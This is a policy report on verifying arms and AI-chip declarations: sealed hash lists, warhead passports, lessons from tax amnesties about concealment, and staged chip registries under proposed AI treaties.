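*Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report by Patton and Podvig for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses a numbered list of this kind. It examines how a state could demonstrate restraint on its own when no agreement gives inspectors access, as has been the case between the United States and Russia since New START expired. In the report's example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to keep at least 200 of them empty. The state publishes the locations of all 300 and a separate hash for each of the 200 empty ones, without revealing which they are.

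Every six months a public source of random numbers selects two entries from the sealed list. Patton and Podvig suggest using the University of Chile's source, which draws on signals such as earthquake readings. The state opens both entries, and another random digit determines which silo it must show. The next day the state opens that silo's door for commercial satellites or streams the opening live. Patton and Podvig argue that one day is too little time to remove a missile unnoticed because the work takes many hours.

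Suppose the state secretly has 150 missiles in its silos instead of 100, so that 50 of the 200 entries are false. Each demonstration then has a 25 per cent chance of landing on a loaded silo, and after eight demonstrations, or four years, the chance of exposure is 90 per cent.

The state could cheat more safely by listing 50 of its 150 empty silos twice. Every silo it had to show would then be empty. Patton and Podvig draw two entries to guard against this, but they acknowledge that the chance of finding a duplicate is small. In this example it is one in 400 per demonstration. If the list stayed fixed for ten years, the 40 draws would have about an 80 per cent chance of including both entries for at least one silo. But the state may replace the list whenever it likes, after which the earlier draws no longer help. The North Korean scheme avoids this problem because each location has only one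 place in the tree.

A complete list is easier to establish here because satellites can see the silos, and because the list covers empty silos, which a state has no reason to leave off a list that counts in its favour. The demonstrations do not cover missiles on trucks or in warehouses.

### A passport for each warhead

The list of North Korean sites would go out of date as weapons were moved. Philippe and his co-authors suggest sealing a new declaration at regular intervals and including the hash of the previous one, so that the state cannot later change its earlier declarations. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) applies this idea to individual American and Russian warheads. The scheme would create movement records for warheads like those START required for missiles, without revealing the records as they come in.

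Each warhead has a "passport". Whenever workers move, repair or dismantle the warhead, its owner writes an entry with the time, place, operation and people responsible. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous one in that passport. The other country receives only a hash of the new entry, so it cannot tell which warhead the entry concerns or how many warheads there are.

The owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the new entry follows the treaty's rules, given the previous entry, without revealing the information behind it. For example, if the rules allow 72 to 80 hours for a rail journey, the proof shows, without revealing the route, that the recorded journey time was within that range. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, the owner has to declare an exception and explain it.

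At agreed intervals, the other country chooses entries and asks to see particular details, so the owner does not control the order of disclosure. A single answer can also allow the other country to infer details it was not shown. For example, if Russia learns that an entry records maintenance in Texas and sees its link to the previous entry, it can infer that the warhead was already in Texas at that point.

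A prototype took about 37 minutes to prepare each proof and less than 25 milliseconds to check it. The checking country would need to store about 22 gigabytes, even with 10,000 updates a day for 30 years.

The system's main weakness is that a state can leave warheads out from the start. If it never creates passports for ten of its warheads, all its other proofs will still be valid. Perry argues that the two countries' own inventory databases are reliable, because keeping a false second set of books could lead to lost warheads and foreign intelligence might expose it. That argument is strongest for warheads in regular use. Ten warheads in a sealed bunker need few database entries, and because the system hides the total, the other country has no declared number to compare with its own estimate. Perry expects inspections and other monitoring to remain necessary.

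### Whether a seal would last

Disarmament and its verification can take decades, as they did in South Africa, so a sealed declaration might have to withstand advances in code-breaking for that long.

On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American standards institute NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers.

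The announcement gives no reason to think that hash functions are affected. The move it urges mainly concerns other tools. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a change to new digital signatures and new ways of establishing secret keys. One of the new signature standards is built from hash functions, which is mildly reassuring, though the standard does not rely on every hash-function property that a sealed declaration needs.

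The basic North Korean scheme needs only hashes and random numbers. A state that sealed a series of declarations would also sign them and might have to replace its signature method. The warhead passport is more exposed because its zero-knowledge proofs rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. A state that forged these proofs could make an illegal movement look legal.

Even so, the announcement shows that someone can discover a weakness and keep the details private. The consequences for a sealed declaration depend on the weakness. If a state secretly knew how to produce two texts with the same hash, it could prepare two declarations at the start and decide later which to open. If others discovered the method only after the state had sealed an honest declaration, that alone would not let the state replace it, because the state would have to match an existing hash,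 which is harder. A method for recovering texts from their hashes would threaten the secrecy of the sites.

Philippe and his co-authors propose combining several hash functions so that the seal stays secure as long as one of them does. Perry's version places an American hash and a Russian one side by side. A forger would have to break both, but this arrangement protects secrecy less well because a leak from either hash would reveal the text. More elaborate combinations can protect against both forgery and leaks.

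If doubts arise about a hash function, the state can seal the same list again with a new one. When it later opens an entry, the text has to match both codes. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes a similar shift in government advice, towards being able to change algorithms instead of trusting any one of them. The state may get some warning. Researchers expected an attack on SHA-1, an older hash function, for years before they produced two documents with the same code in 2017. AI may shorten such warnings. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher, though neither affected systems in use.

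Sealing the list again prevents the state from changing it, but it cannot restore secrecy, because the other side can keep the old codes and any hashes it received with opened entries. Fetter's version puts secrecy at greater risk, because the other side could read every location at once if it broke the encryption.

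## Which features of a schedule encouraged hiding across the cases

The cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to blame hiding on any one feature of a schedule. Studies of tax amnesties can help, because they cover thousands of people who faced a similar choice. In an amnesty, a government lets people declare unpaid taxes or hidden wealth at a reduced penalty, usually for a limited time.

| | South Africa | Iraq | Soviet Union (CFE) | United States and Soviet Union (START) | Syria | North Korea (1992) |
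|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the schedule | Its own government, then IAEA rules | UN Security Council, after a war | 22 states, by negotiation | Two equals, by negotiation | United States, Russia and OPCW, under threat of air strikes | IAEA rules, after it joined the NPT |
| Declaration window | Reported after 44 days | 15 days | At signature, plus 90 days for corrections | At signature, then an update on entry into force | 30 days | Reported after 24 days |
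| Count date | After it had melted down the bombs | Played no part | Day of signature | New data every six months | Played no part | Played no part |
| Timing of reward | Main American sanctions ended before the report | Oil sales only after full disarmament | Matching limits | Matching limits | No air strikes, from the start | None in the agreement |
| Treatment of corrections | Confession went unpunished | Admissions brought suspicion and no relief | Negotiation | Routine, through a commission | Amendments allowed; votes suspended in 2021 | Dispute over samples ended in a walkout |
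| Records of destruction | Good for uranium, poor for designs | Almost none for secret destruction | Inspectors watched west of the Urals only | Notices and visible remains | Good for the declared stock only | Waste sites disguised |
| Outside knowledge | Test site, but apparently not the bomb factory | Supplier records, photographs, a defector | Satellites, Soviet briefings | Satellites | Samples, chemical attacks | Samples, satellite photographs |
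| Later found hidden | Six bombs, already dismantled | 85 of 133 missiles, most chemical munitions, all biological weapons | Perhaps 4,000 items, besides 57,300 moved lawfully | A museum mock-up | More than 70 bombs and rockets | Plutonium, amount unknown |

Several of these features occur together. Iraq had the shortest window, an all-or-nothing reward and a schedule its enemies had imposed, so comparing it with START cannot show which of the three encouraged hiding.

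### Knowing the count date in advance

The Soviet Union moved its tanks beyond the Urals before the CFE count, and South Africa removed the uranium from its bomb factory before its own count date. Both could then truthfully leave them out of their reports. Iraq, Syria and North Korea had no such date and still hid things. Knowing the date in advance therefore seems to affect how a state keeps things off its list more than whether it does.

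Tax amnesties provide a more direct test. If an amnesty covers recent debts, a taxpayer who hears that one is coming can stop paying and wait for it. *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties* (Ross and Buckwalter, 2013) examines tax revenue just before American state amnesties between 1982 and 2011. States collected more in those months if their amnesties excluded recent debts. The paper estimates that taxpayers had deliberately delayed paying 4.3 to 6.4 per cent of the money an average amnesty recovered, or 12.9 to 16.5 per cent by a second statistical method.

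An earlier cut-off date removes this incentive. Indiana's 2026 amnesty covers only taxes from 2023 or before, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026). Negotiators would find this harder to do with weapons, because inspectors would need evidence of where each tank was two years earlier, whereas a tax office knows which year a debt belongs to.

### The length of the window and the risk of discovery

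The states with the shortest windows in the table hid weapons or material. This is weak evidence against short windows, because these states were also under heavy pressure, and haste does not explain Iraq's omissions. Syria omitted items even though inspectors arrived before its full declaration was due.

Switzerland's tax amnesty has no closing date. Since 2010, anyone who has hidden wealth from the tax authorities has been able to declare it once without a fine or prosecution. In 2017 the authorities began to receive information on residents' foreign bank accounts automatically, under an exchange announced in 2013. Baselgia (2023), in *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information*, compared the growth in disclosures with an unaffected control group and found that nearly 70 per cent of the 155,658 taxpayers who came forward by 2020 did so because of the new exchange. This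 group accounted for just over half of the 66.4 billion francs disclosed. The amnesty had been available for years, but most participants used it only when discovery became likely. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because Switzerland previously had no outside reports on these accounts.

In *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets*, Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo (2025) use two decades of tax records to compare three amnesties that Argentina ran within seven years. The amnesties of 2009 and 2013–15 revealed assets worth 0.5 to 1.3 per cent of GDP. The 2016 amnesty revealed 21 per cent, although it charged up to 15 per cent of an asset's value, compared with at most 8 per cent in 2009 and nothing in 2013–15. By then Argentina had signed agreements to receive information from Switzerland, Uruguay and the United States. The information did not start arriving until 2018, so people were responding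 to a risk they expected. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo cannot separate the effect of that expected risk from the effects of a more trusted government, tax cuts and a large advertising campaign.

The 2016 window lasted nine months, but the top rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent at the end of December, and most disclosures came that month. A rate that rises partway through a window can evidently lead people to declare earlier.

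News of a leak can prompt disclosure, just as a deadline can. Bethmann and Kvasnicka (2026) found that voluntary disclosures involving Swiss banks rose immediately when the media reported that German authorities had bought data from bank whistleblowers. Hussein Kamil's defection similarly prompted Iraq to disclose more.

The risk of discovery deters hiding only if discovery has consequences. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated a treaty on missile defences and was far too large to hide. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, conclude that Soviet leaders expected detection but thought they could tolerate the American response. Syria's leaders probably made a similar judgement.

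### When the reward arrives

Iraq was to receive little of value until it had disarmed completely, while Syria received its main reward at the start. Both hid weapons, so neither arrangement worked with an unwilling government. Iraq's all-or-nothing reward did more to discourage later cooperation than to cause its first false declaration.

South Africa is a partial exception to the idea that early rewards remove the reason to disclose. It confessed after receiving much of its reward, but only as the secret became harder to keep. None of the six schedules rewarded an unwilling state step by step for making its declaration more complete, so we cannot tell from these cases whether that approach works. North Korea's 2008 declaration came closest, but the two sides disagreed over what the reward was for.

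Argentina's amnesty also shows how a government can break its side of the bargain after disclosure. In 2016 it cut the wealth tax and proposed to abolish it from 2019, which helped persuade rich people to declare foreign assets. In December 2018 the same government dropped the repeal. Its successor set a top rate of 2.25 per cent on foreign assets, compared with 1.25 per cent before the amnesty. People who had declared their assets had already given the tax authorities the information needed to tax them. This is a financial version of exposure cost. A state considering a declaration has more to fear from a change of government abroad than these taxpayers had from one at home.

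### Late corrections

Corrections went most smoothly under START, where the museum mock-up was harmless, and worst in Iraq, where they increased suspicion. But leniency did not make Syria honest. The government amended its declaration several times without closing the main gaps.

Punishing past concealment can lead people to correct their behaviour without admitting anything. In 2009 the United States pressed Swiss banks for customers' names and ran a programme offering reduced penalties to people who declared foreign accounts and paid back taxes. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2018) used confidential tax records to see who responded. The number of people reporting foreign accounts for the first time rose from about 40,000 a year to 90,000, but only about 15,000 of them joined the programme. Most of the others who responded to the crackdown seem to have started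 reporting their accounts without admitting that they had hidden them before. Their reported investment income also rose.

Iraq secretly destroyed its hidden missiles, much as a taxpayer might start paying the right tax without disclosing past evasion. A tax office can accept such a quiet correction because it will collect the tax from now on, but weapons inspectors can't, because without an account of the past they don't know whether anything is still missing.

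If a state can always correct its declaration without penalty, however, it can hide its weapons first and confess only if the inspectors turn out to be good. Suppose again that the hidden missiles are worth 4 and the penalty for getting caught is 6, and leave aside the reward and the loss from exposure. Hiding is then worth $4(1-p)-6p = 4-10p$, where $p$ is the chance of detection, and declaring everything at the start is worth zero. The state thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8, and will learn which before deciding whether to correct its declaration.

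| Cost of a late correction | If $p$ is 0.3 | If $p$ is 0.8 | Average value of hiding at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps hiding: +1 | Corrects: 0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Keeps hiding: +1 | Corrects: −2 | −0.5 |
| 5 | Keeps hiding: +1 | Keeps hiding: −4 | −1.5 |

If there is no penalty for correcting a declaration late, the state hides the missiles and waits. A penalty of 2 leads it to declare them at the start. A penalty of 5 does too, but if the state has already hidden the missiles because it underestimated the inspectors, it will not confess. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that correcting a declaration late should leave a state worse off than declaring at the start, but better off than continuing to hide.

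Arms control agreements often include ways to respond to a violation without ending the agreement. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point to the joint commissions that American–Soviet treaties have used since 1972 and the Iran nuclear deal, which allowed sanctions to be restored after a violation and lifted again if Iran reversed it. Such responses could make a late correction less damaging to a state than continued hiding, though the threat to restore sanctions has to be credible.

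### Whether repeated amnesties teach people to wait

American states have offered well over 100 tax amnesties since the 1980s, often calling each one a last chance. *An Examination of Firms' Responses to Tax Forgiveness* (Shevlin, Thornock and Williams, 2016) compared public companies based in states that offered amnesties with similar companies elsewhere. After a state's first amnesty, its companies' effective state tax rate fell by 0.64 percentage points relative to the others. It fell by 0.69 points after a second amnesty and by 1.25 after a third or later one. These are large changes for a rate that averages about 5.5 per cent, though small companies account for most of the effect.

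The companies may have been waiting for another amnesty, or may have concluded that the state was bad at catching evaders. States also tend to offer amnesties when they are short of money, and a weak economy could affect companies' taxes in other ways. Bayer, Oberhofer and Winner (2014), in *The Occurrence of Tax Amnesties*, therefore treat the amnesty itself as the result of a strategic game between taxpayers and the government.

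A randomised experiment avoids this problem. In 2020 the Dominican tax authority randomly assigned about 125,000 taxpayers with debts to receive one of four messages about an amnesty or no message. *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties* (Gil, Holz and colleagues, 2023) reports that 18.3 per cent of those who received no message joined the amnesty. A plain reminder raised participation by 0.99 percentage points and a message that added "This is your last chance" raised it by 1.07, a statistically indistinguishable difference. The country had held amnesties in 2001, 2007 and 2012, so many people may not have believed the warning. Among the largest employers, however, the last-chance message raised participation by about 5 points. Only a message that mentioned prison clearly increased the average amount paid, by about 25 per cent.

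Gil and colleagues found no sign that people who received messages paid less tax afterwards, but their estimates are imprecise. The studies together suggest that some businesses learn from repeated amnesties to wait for the next one, but that this effect is too small to explain most tax evasion. Indiana excludes anyone who used its previous two amnesties, but inspectors cannot easily refuse a state's third correction to its declaration, because they still need the information.

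### Destroying weapons before inspectors arrive

South Africa and Iraq both destroyed weapons before inspectors could watch, but the lack of evidence did more lasting damage than the order of the steps. For example, Iraq secretly destroyed missiles and chemical munitions in the same period, yet inspectors could account for nearly all the imported missiles but not for thousands of the munitions. Iraq's intentions cannot explain this difference, which arose because the missiles had better outside records and more identifiable remains.

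Letting a state destroy its weapons before inspection still tempts it to hide that the programme ever existed, as South Africa planned to do. A schedule that allows early destruction therefore needs to require the state to keep numbered parts, samples or remains that inspectors can examine later.

### Reports that must agree

START required regular reports, while Iraq and Syria made one-off declarations. Little hiding came to light under START, but both sides had consented to the treaty and could watch large missiles by satellite, so it is hard to say how much the regular reports discouraged hiding.

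Tax data support the narrower claim that repeated reports make it harder to hide something again after declaring it. In Switzerland, people who joined the amnesty reported over 50 per cent more wealth on average, and Baselgia found that they kept reporting it in later years. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo found a similar lasting increase in Argentina. They explain that a tax office can compare one year's wealth with the next, so a declared asset is hard to remove from the record without attracting attention. Repeated reports are much less useful against an asset that was left out of the first report.

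### Where tax amnesties stop being a guide

A government can audit taxpayers, seize their property and imprison them. In the Dominican experiment, reminders of these powers had the largest effect on payments. No court can compel a state in the same way, and any permanent member of the Security Council can block sanctions or the use of force.

People who use a tax amnesty keep most of what they declare, whereas a disarming state gives up its weapons and may fear an attack. Tax offices can also accept partial success. The American crackdown on offshore accounts brought out about $100 billion of the estimated $1,000 billion that Americans held offshore. That was worthwhile for the treasury, but a disarmament agreement that uncovered only a tenth of a secret arsenal would be a failure.

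The amount an amnesty raises can overstate how much it uncovers. New Hampshire's most recent amnesty collected $103.8 million, but $79.5 million of that came from cases its auditors were already pursuing, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts. Iraq's early declarations also contained much that its leaders thought outsiders already knew.

### Concealment that nobody has found

The last row of the table lists only the hiding that people discovered or governments admitted, so it partly reflects how hard anyone looked. Suppose five out of ten states hide weapons under each of two types of schedule. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of the hiders under one type and 20 per cent under the other, they will find four and one respectively, and the schedule with better inspections will appear to encourage four times as much hiding.

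Hiding is more likely to be discovered in countries whose sites and records are examined closely, which biases the comparison between these cases. Iraq had unusually intrusive inspections for seven years, and then an invading army captured its archives. Syria's new government opened its predecessor's files. No outsider has had comparable access to Soviet or American missile bases, and South Africa destroyed many of its papers. START's clean record is therefore good evidence that neither side hid a large, active force, but weaker evidence that neither kept a few missiles in storage.

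Researchers also tend to choose cases because something went wrong. All four cases that Koch and colleagues examine are violations, including Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, and they acknowledge that the sample may be skewed. With six cases that differ in at least six features, no statistical method could isolate the effect of each feature.

### Schedule design or political intent

Koch and colleagues put more weight on politics. They argue that governments are more likely to break agreements they were forced to accept, and that the most important factor may be how much each side cares about the outcome. They also think authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat, though democratic Germany violated Versailles in the 1920s. A defeated state like Iraq had reasons to resist that the United States and the Soviet Union lacked when they negotiated START as equals.

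Syria is the best evidence for this view. The treaty and the rules for declarations stayed the same when Assad fell, but disclosure improved sharply. The new government also had more to gain from disclosure, so the change of government was not the only difference.

The best evidence that design matters comes from the Soviet Union, which signed the CFE Treaty and START eight months apart. The treaties covered different weapons, but the same leaders had much less room to avoid a count under START because it applied to missiles wherever they were based.

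Political intent probably explains most of the initial decisions to hide weapons, including those of Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2013. The schedule's design mattered more once a government no longer wanted the weapons, as in Iraq by the mid-1990s, when missing records and doubts that disclosure would be rewarded hindered an honest account.

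## Declaring AI chips in stages

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. As of early December 2026, no agreement requires a country to tell another how many it has. Researchers have proposed that states declare their chips much as the United States and the Soviet Union declared their missiles. Most AI chips come from a few factories whose owners keep sales records, which should make a declaration easier to check. Iraq's imported missiles were easy to account for for a similar reason, because the supplier had a list of them.

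### What chip owners have to report now

The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, but nothing they agreed to requires anyone to count chips. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Both governments described the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

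American export law comes closer, because a company that needs a licence has to tell the government where its chips are going. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for some sales to China. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of that chip's shipments to American customers, and the buyer had to screen out unauthorised remote users.

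A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls by using data centres in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Sites networked to work as one count together towards this threshold. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, counts as 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s.

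Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Applying reveals that an operator has been serving Chinese companies, and the law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's claims about the legality of some past arrangements are contestable. Applying could amount to admitting a violation, which gives some operators a reason not to apply. The firm also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers. Like moving tanks beyond the Urals, this is lawful but could reduce what the rule covers.

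Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, is adding checks of its own. On 30 November it announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date, and the research centre CSET says such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, a check could not reliably distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

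The Chip Security Act, a bill not yet passed, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence package. Sellers could comply through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The American chip industry's association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

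All these measures give the US government information about chips abroad but give China none about American chips, so they could supply at most half of a mutual declaration.

### What researchers have proposed

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to check that owners use their declared chips as they claim, which is close to checking correctness, and that nobody has undeclared chips to break the rules with, which is close to checking completeness. The paper proposes six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could eventually verify compliance on its own. But the technical methods still need years of work, and until then a determined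 state could probably defeat them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, but they depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme that could begin with existing technology. Each country would report which of its data centres house AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry of them. Inspectors would visit to check that a random sample of the listed chips was there, and cameras would monitor the sites between visits if necessary. Chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away when Scher and Thiergart wrote.

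The most detailed timetable is in the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, move it to a declared facility, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers.

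Each country would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction. An owner therefore could not explain missing items by claiming, as Iraq did, to have destroyed them unobserved.

The draft also forbids breaking up clusters to stay below the limit, but only once the treaty is in force. Negotiation and ratification could give owners a year or more of warning, as the CFE talks gave the Soviet army.

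Scher and colleagues also consider a tiered version. Countries would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s' worth of chips in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it might also give states more opportunity to hide chips. The early tiers would reveal little about a state's honesty because they cover the sites that are hardest to hide.

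### Why track chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips through the supply chain than rely on finding secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which house AI chips, and AI chips are hard to distinguish from other computers at a distance. Several small sites can also work together as one large one. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

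The supply chain is much narrower. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to print them, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 facilities fabricate leading AI chips.

The makers' records allow a form of reconciliation:

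$N_{missing} = N_{delivered} - N_{exported} - N_{destroyed} - N_{declared}$

Suppose suppliers delivered 1,150,000 chips to a country, which has since exported 90,000 and destroyed 60,000. It should have a million left. If it declares 980,000, then 20,000 are unaccounted for. The delivery figure comes from outside the country, and the receiving countries can confirm the exports. The destruction figure is the hardest to verify, because a company that threw away broken chips before the treaty had no reason to keep proof.

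Unlike the missiles in the cave, a chip left off a declaration may still appear in the seller's ledger. Inspectors can pick serial numbers from the ledger and ask to see those chips. If 2 per cent are missing, a random sample of 150 has a $1 - 0.98^{150}$, or 95 per cent, chance of including at least one missing chip.

One missing chip proves little, though. If an honest country has lost track of 1 per cent of its chips, there is a 78 per cent chance that the same sample includes at least one of them. Inspectors would need to draw a larger sample and count the chips the country failed to produce. Out of 2,000 serial numbers, an honest country with 1 per cent missing would fail to produce about 20 chips. A country that had also hidden 2 per cent would fail to produce about 60, a difference too large to be due to chance.

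### What 20,000 missing chips could do

A 2 per cent error in records of one million chips leaves 20,000 unaccounted for. Suppose each uses 700 watts and can perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, roughly the figures for an H100. Together they draw 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so in that time they perform

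$20{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 6.9 \times 10^{25}$

operations. The table repeats the calculation for Nvidia's newer B200, which uses about 1,000 watts and performs about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second in the same number format. It belongs to the Blackwell generation, which Congress is moving to keep out of China.

| | H100-class chip | B200 |
|---|---|---|
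| Power drawn by 20,000 chips | 14 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Operations in 100 days | $6.9 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Time to reach the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ | 35 hours | 15 hours |
| Chips needed to reach that limit in 100 days | About 290 | About 130 |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The 20,000 older chips could do that in six days, but they would be far less useful for matching the leading companies. Developers seldom publish how much computing their largest models used. If a frontier training run in 2026 takes $10^{27}$ operations, the B200s would need 21 months for it and the older chips four years, by which time the leaders would probably have moved on.

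How much a 2 per cent gap matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. With a gap of that size, a state could not secretly keep up with the frontier, but in 100 days it could do about 70 times the computing that the draft treaty permits for a training run. To rule out a single illegal 100-day run, the records would have to be accurate to about 0.03 per cent.

The missing chips may also not exist. A distributor might have recorded a delivery twice, or a company might have scrapped chips without telling anyone. The American plutonium accounts were off by a similar percentage, with no sign of theft.

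### A sequence for declaring chips

The earlier cases suggest an order of steps for declaring chips, though no state has tried it. Each step weakens a reason to hide chips but also requires the owner to give up some secrecy.

| Step | Motive it weakens | Secrecy it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Collect makers' and sellers' records, then announce the count date | Keeping chips, because the gap will show | Prices, order sizes and customers, including military ones |
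| Seal a full inventory and open only the totals | Fear of attack | The country's total computing capacity |
| Allow corrections without penalty until inspections begin | Fear of punishment | How the owner got its undeclared chips |
| Inspect sites chosen at random | Keeping chips | Site layouts, equipment and clues to what the chips are doing |
| Release benefits in parts | Keeping chips as insurance against a broken promise | Little, unless the benefit is rented computing, which the host can watch |
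| Monitor new production | Keeping chips as a core for rebuilding | Factories' output, methods and customers |

Chip declarations can start with sales records. Companies keep these for their own purposes and have little reason to alter them before a count date is announced. The count date can then be set in the past, as in Indiana's tax amnesty. This is easier with chips than with tanks, because sales records show who bought each chip, though they may not show where it is now.

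How much this deters hiding depends on how accurate the records are. Suppose inspectors open an inquiry only when the gap is more than twice the typical error (the standard deviation) in an honest country's accounts. About one honest country in 44 would face an inquiry by mistake. If the typical error is 2 per cent of a million chips, a country that hides 20,000 has only a 16 per cent chance of facing an inquiry. If the error is 1 per cent, the chance is 50 per cent, and if it is half a per cent, the chance is 98 per cent.

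**A sealed inventory.** A register of chips also serves as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of consolidating chips is that they are easier to "surveil and disable if necessary", and a state might leave some out of the register for that reason. It could instead list every chip, seal the list, and open the entries in stages. It would have to open the totals for each type of chip immediately so that inspectors could compare them with sales. Sealing would mostly protect smaller and military sites, since satellites can see the largest data centres and newspapers report on them.

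The North Korean proposal arranged its sealed list by map position. Arranging a chip list by serial number would let inspectors choose a chip from the seller's ledger and require the owner to open that entry. Inspectors would then have to visit to check the entry, since it could be false.

Many undeclared chips in China probably reached the country in violation of American export rules, so declaring them could expose the buyers and sellers to prosecution. South Africa's inspectors dealt with a similar problem by agreeing not to ask about foreign suppliers. The United States could make the same promise for purchases before the count date, but it would give up evidence against smuggling networks that may still be operating. Any period for correcting declarations without penalty should end before inspectors show how much they know, so that hiding chips and waiting brings no advantage.

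Inspections do little to reassure an owner that is hiding chips to protect other secrets, and may make it more anxious. The draft treaty would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, such as those of intelligence agencies. Some owners will still refuse. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Inspectors would then have grounds to act without claiming that the refusal proved chips were hidden.

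The obvious reward for China for declaring its chips would be access to better ones, but an American president may soon be unable to promise it. One of the bills attached to the defence package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. This resembles the American position on sanctions relief for Iraq in the 1990s. Chips are also hard to take back once delivered. Rented computing would be a better reward for each stage, because the host can cut it off if the next inspection goes badly. The November rule already requires a licence for large amounts of rented computing.

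Inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication to its data centre. The draft treaty would stop production at any factory where they could not do this. Monitoring has to continue after the last reward, since a state that could secretly replace its hidden chips would have little reason to give them up.

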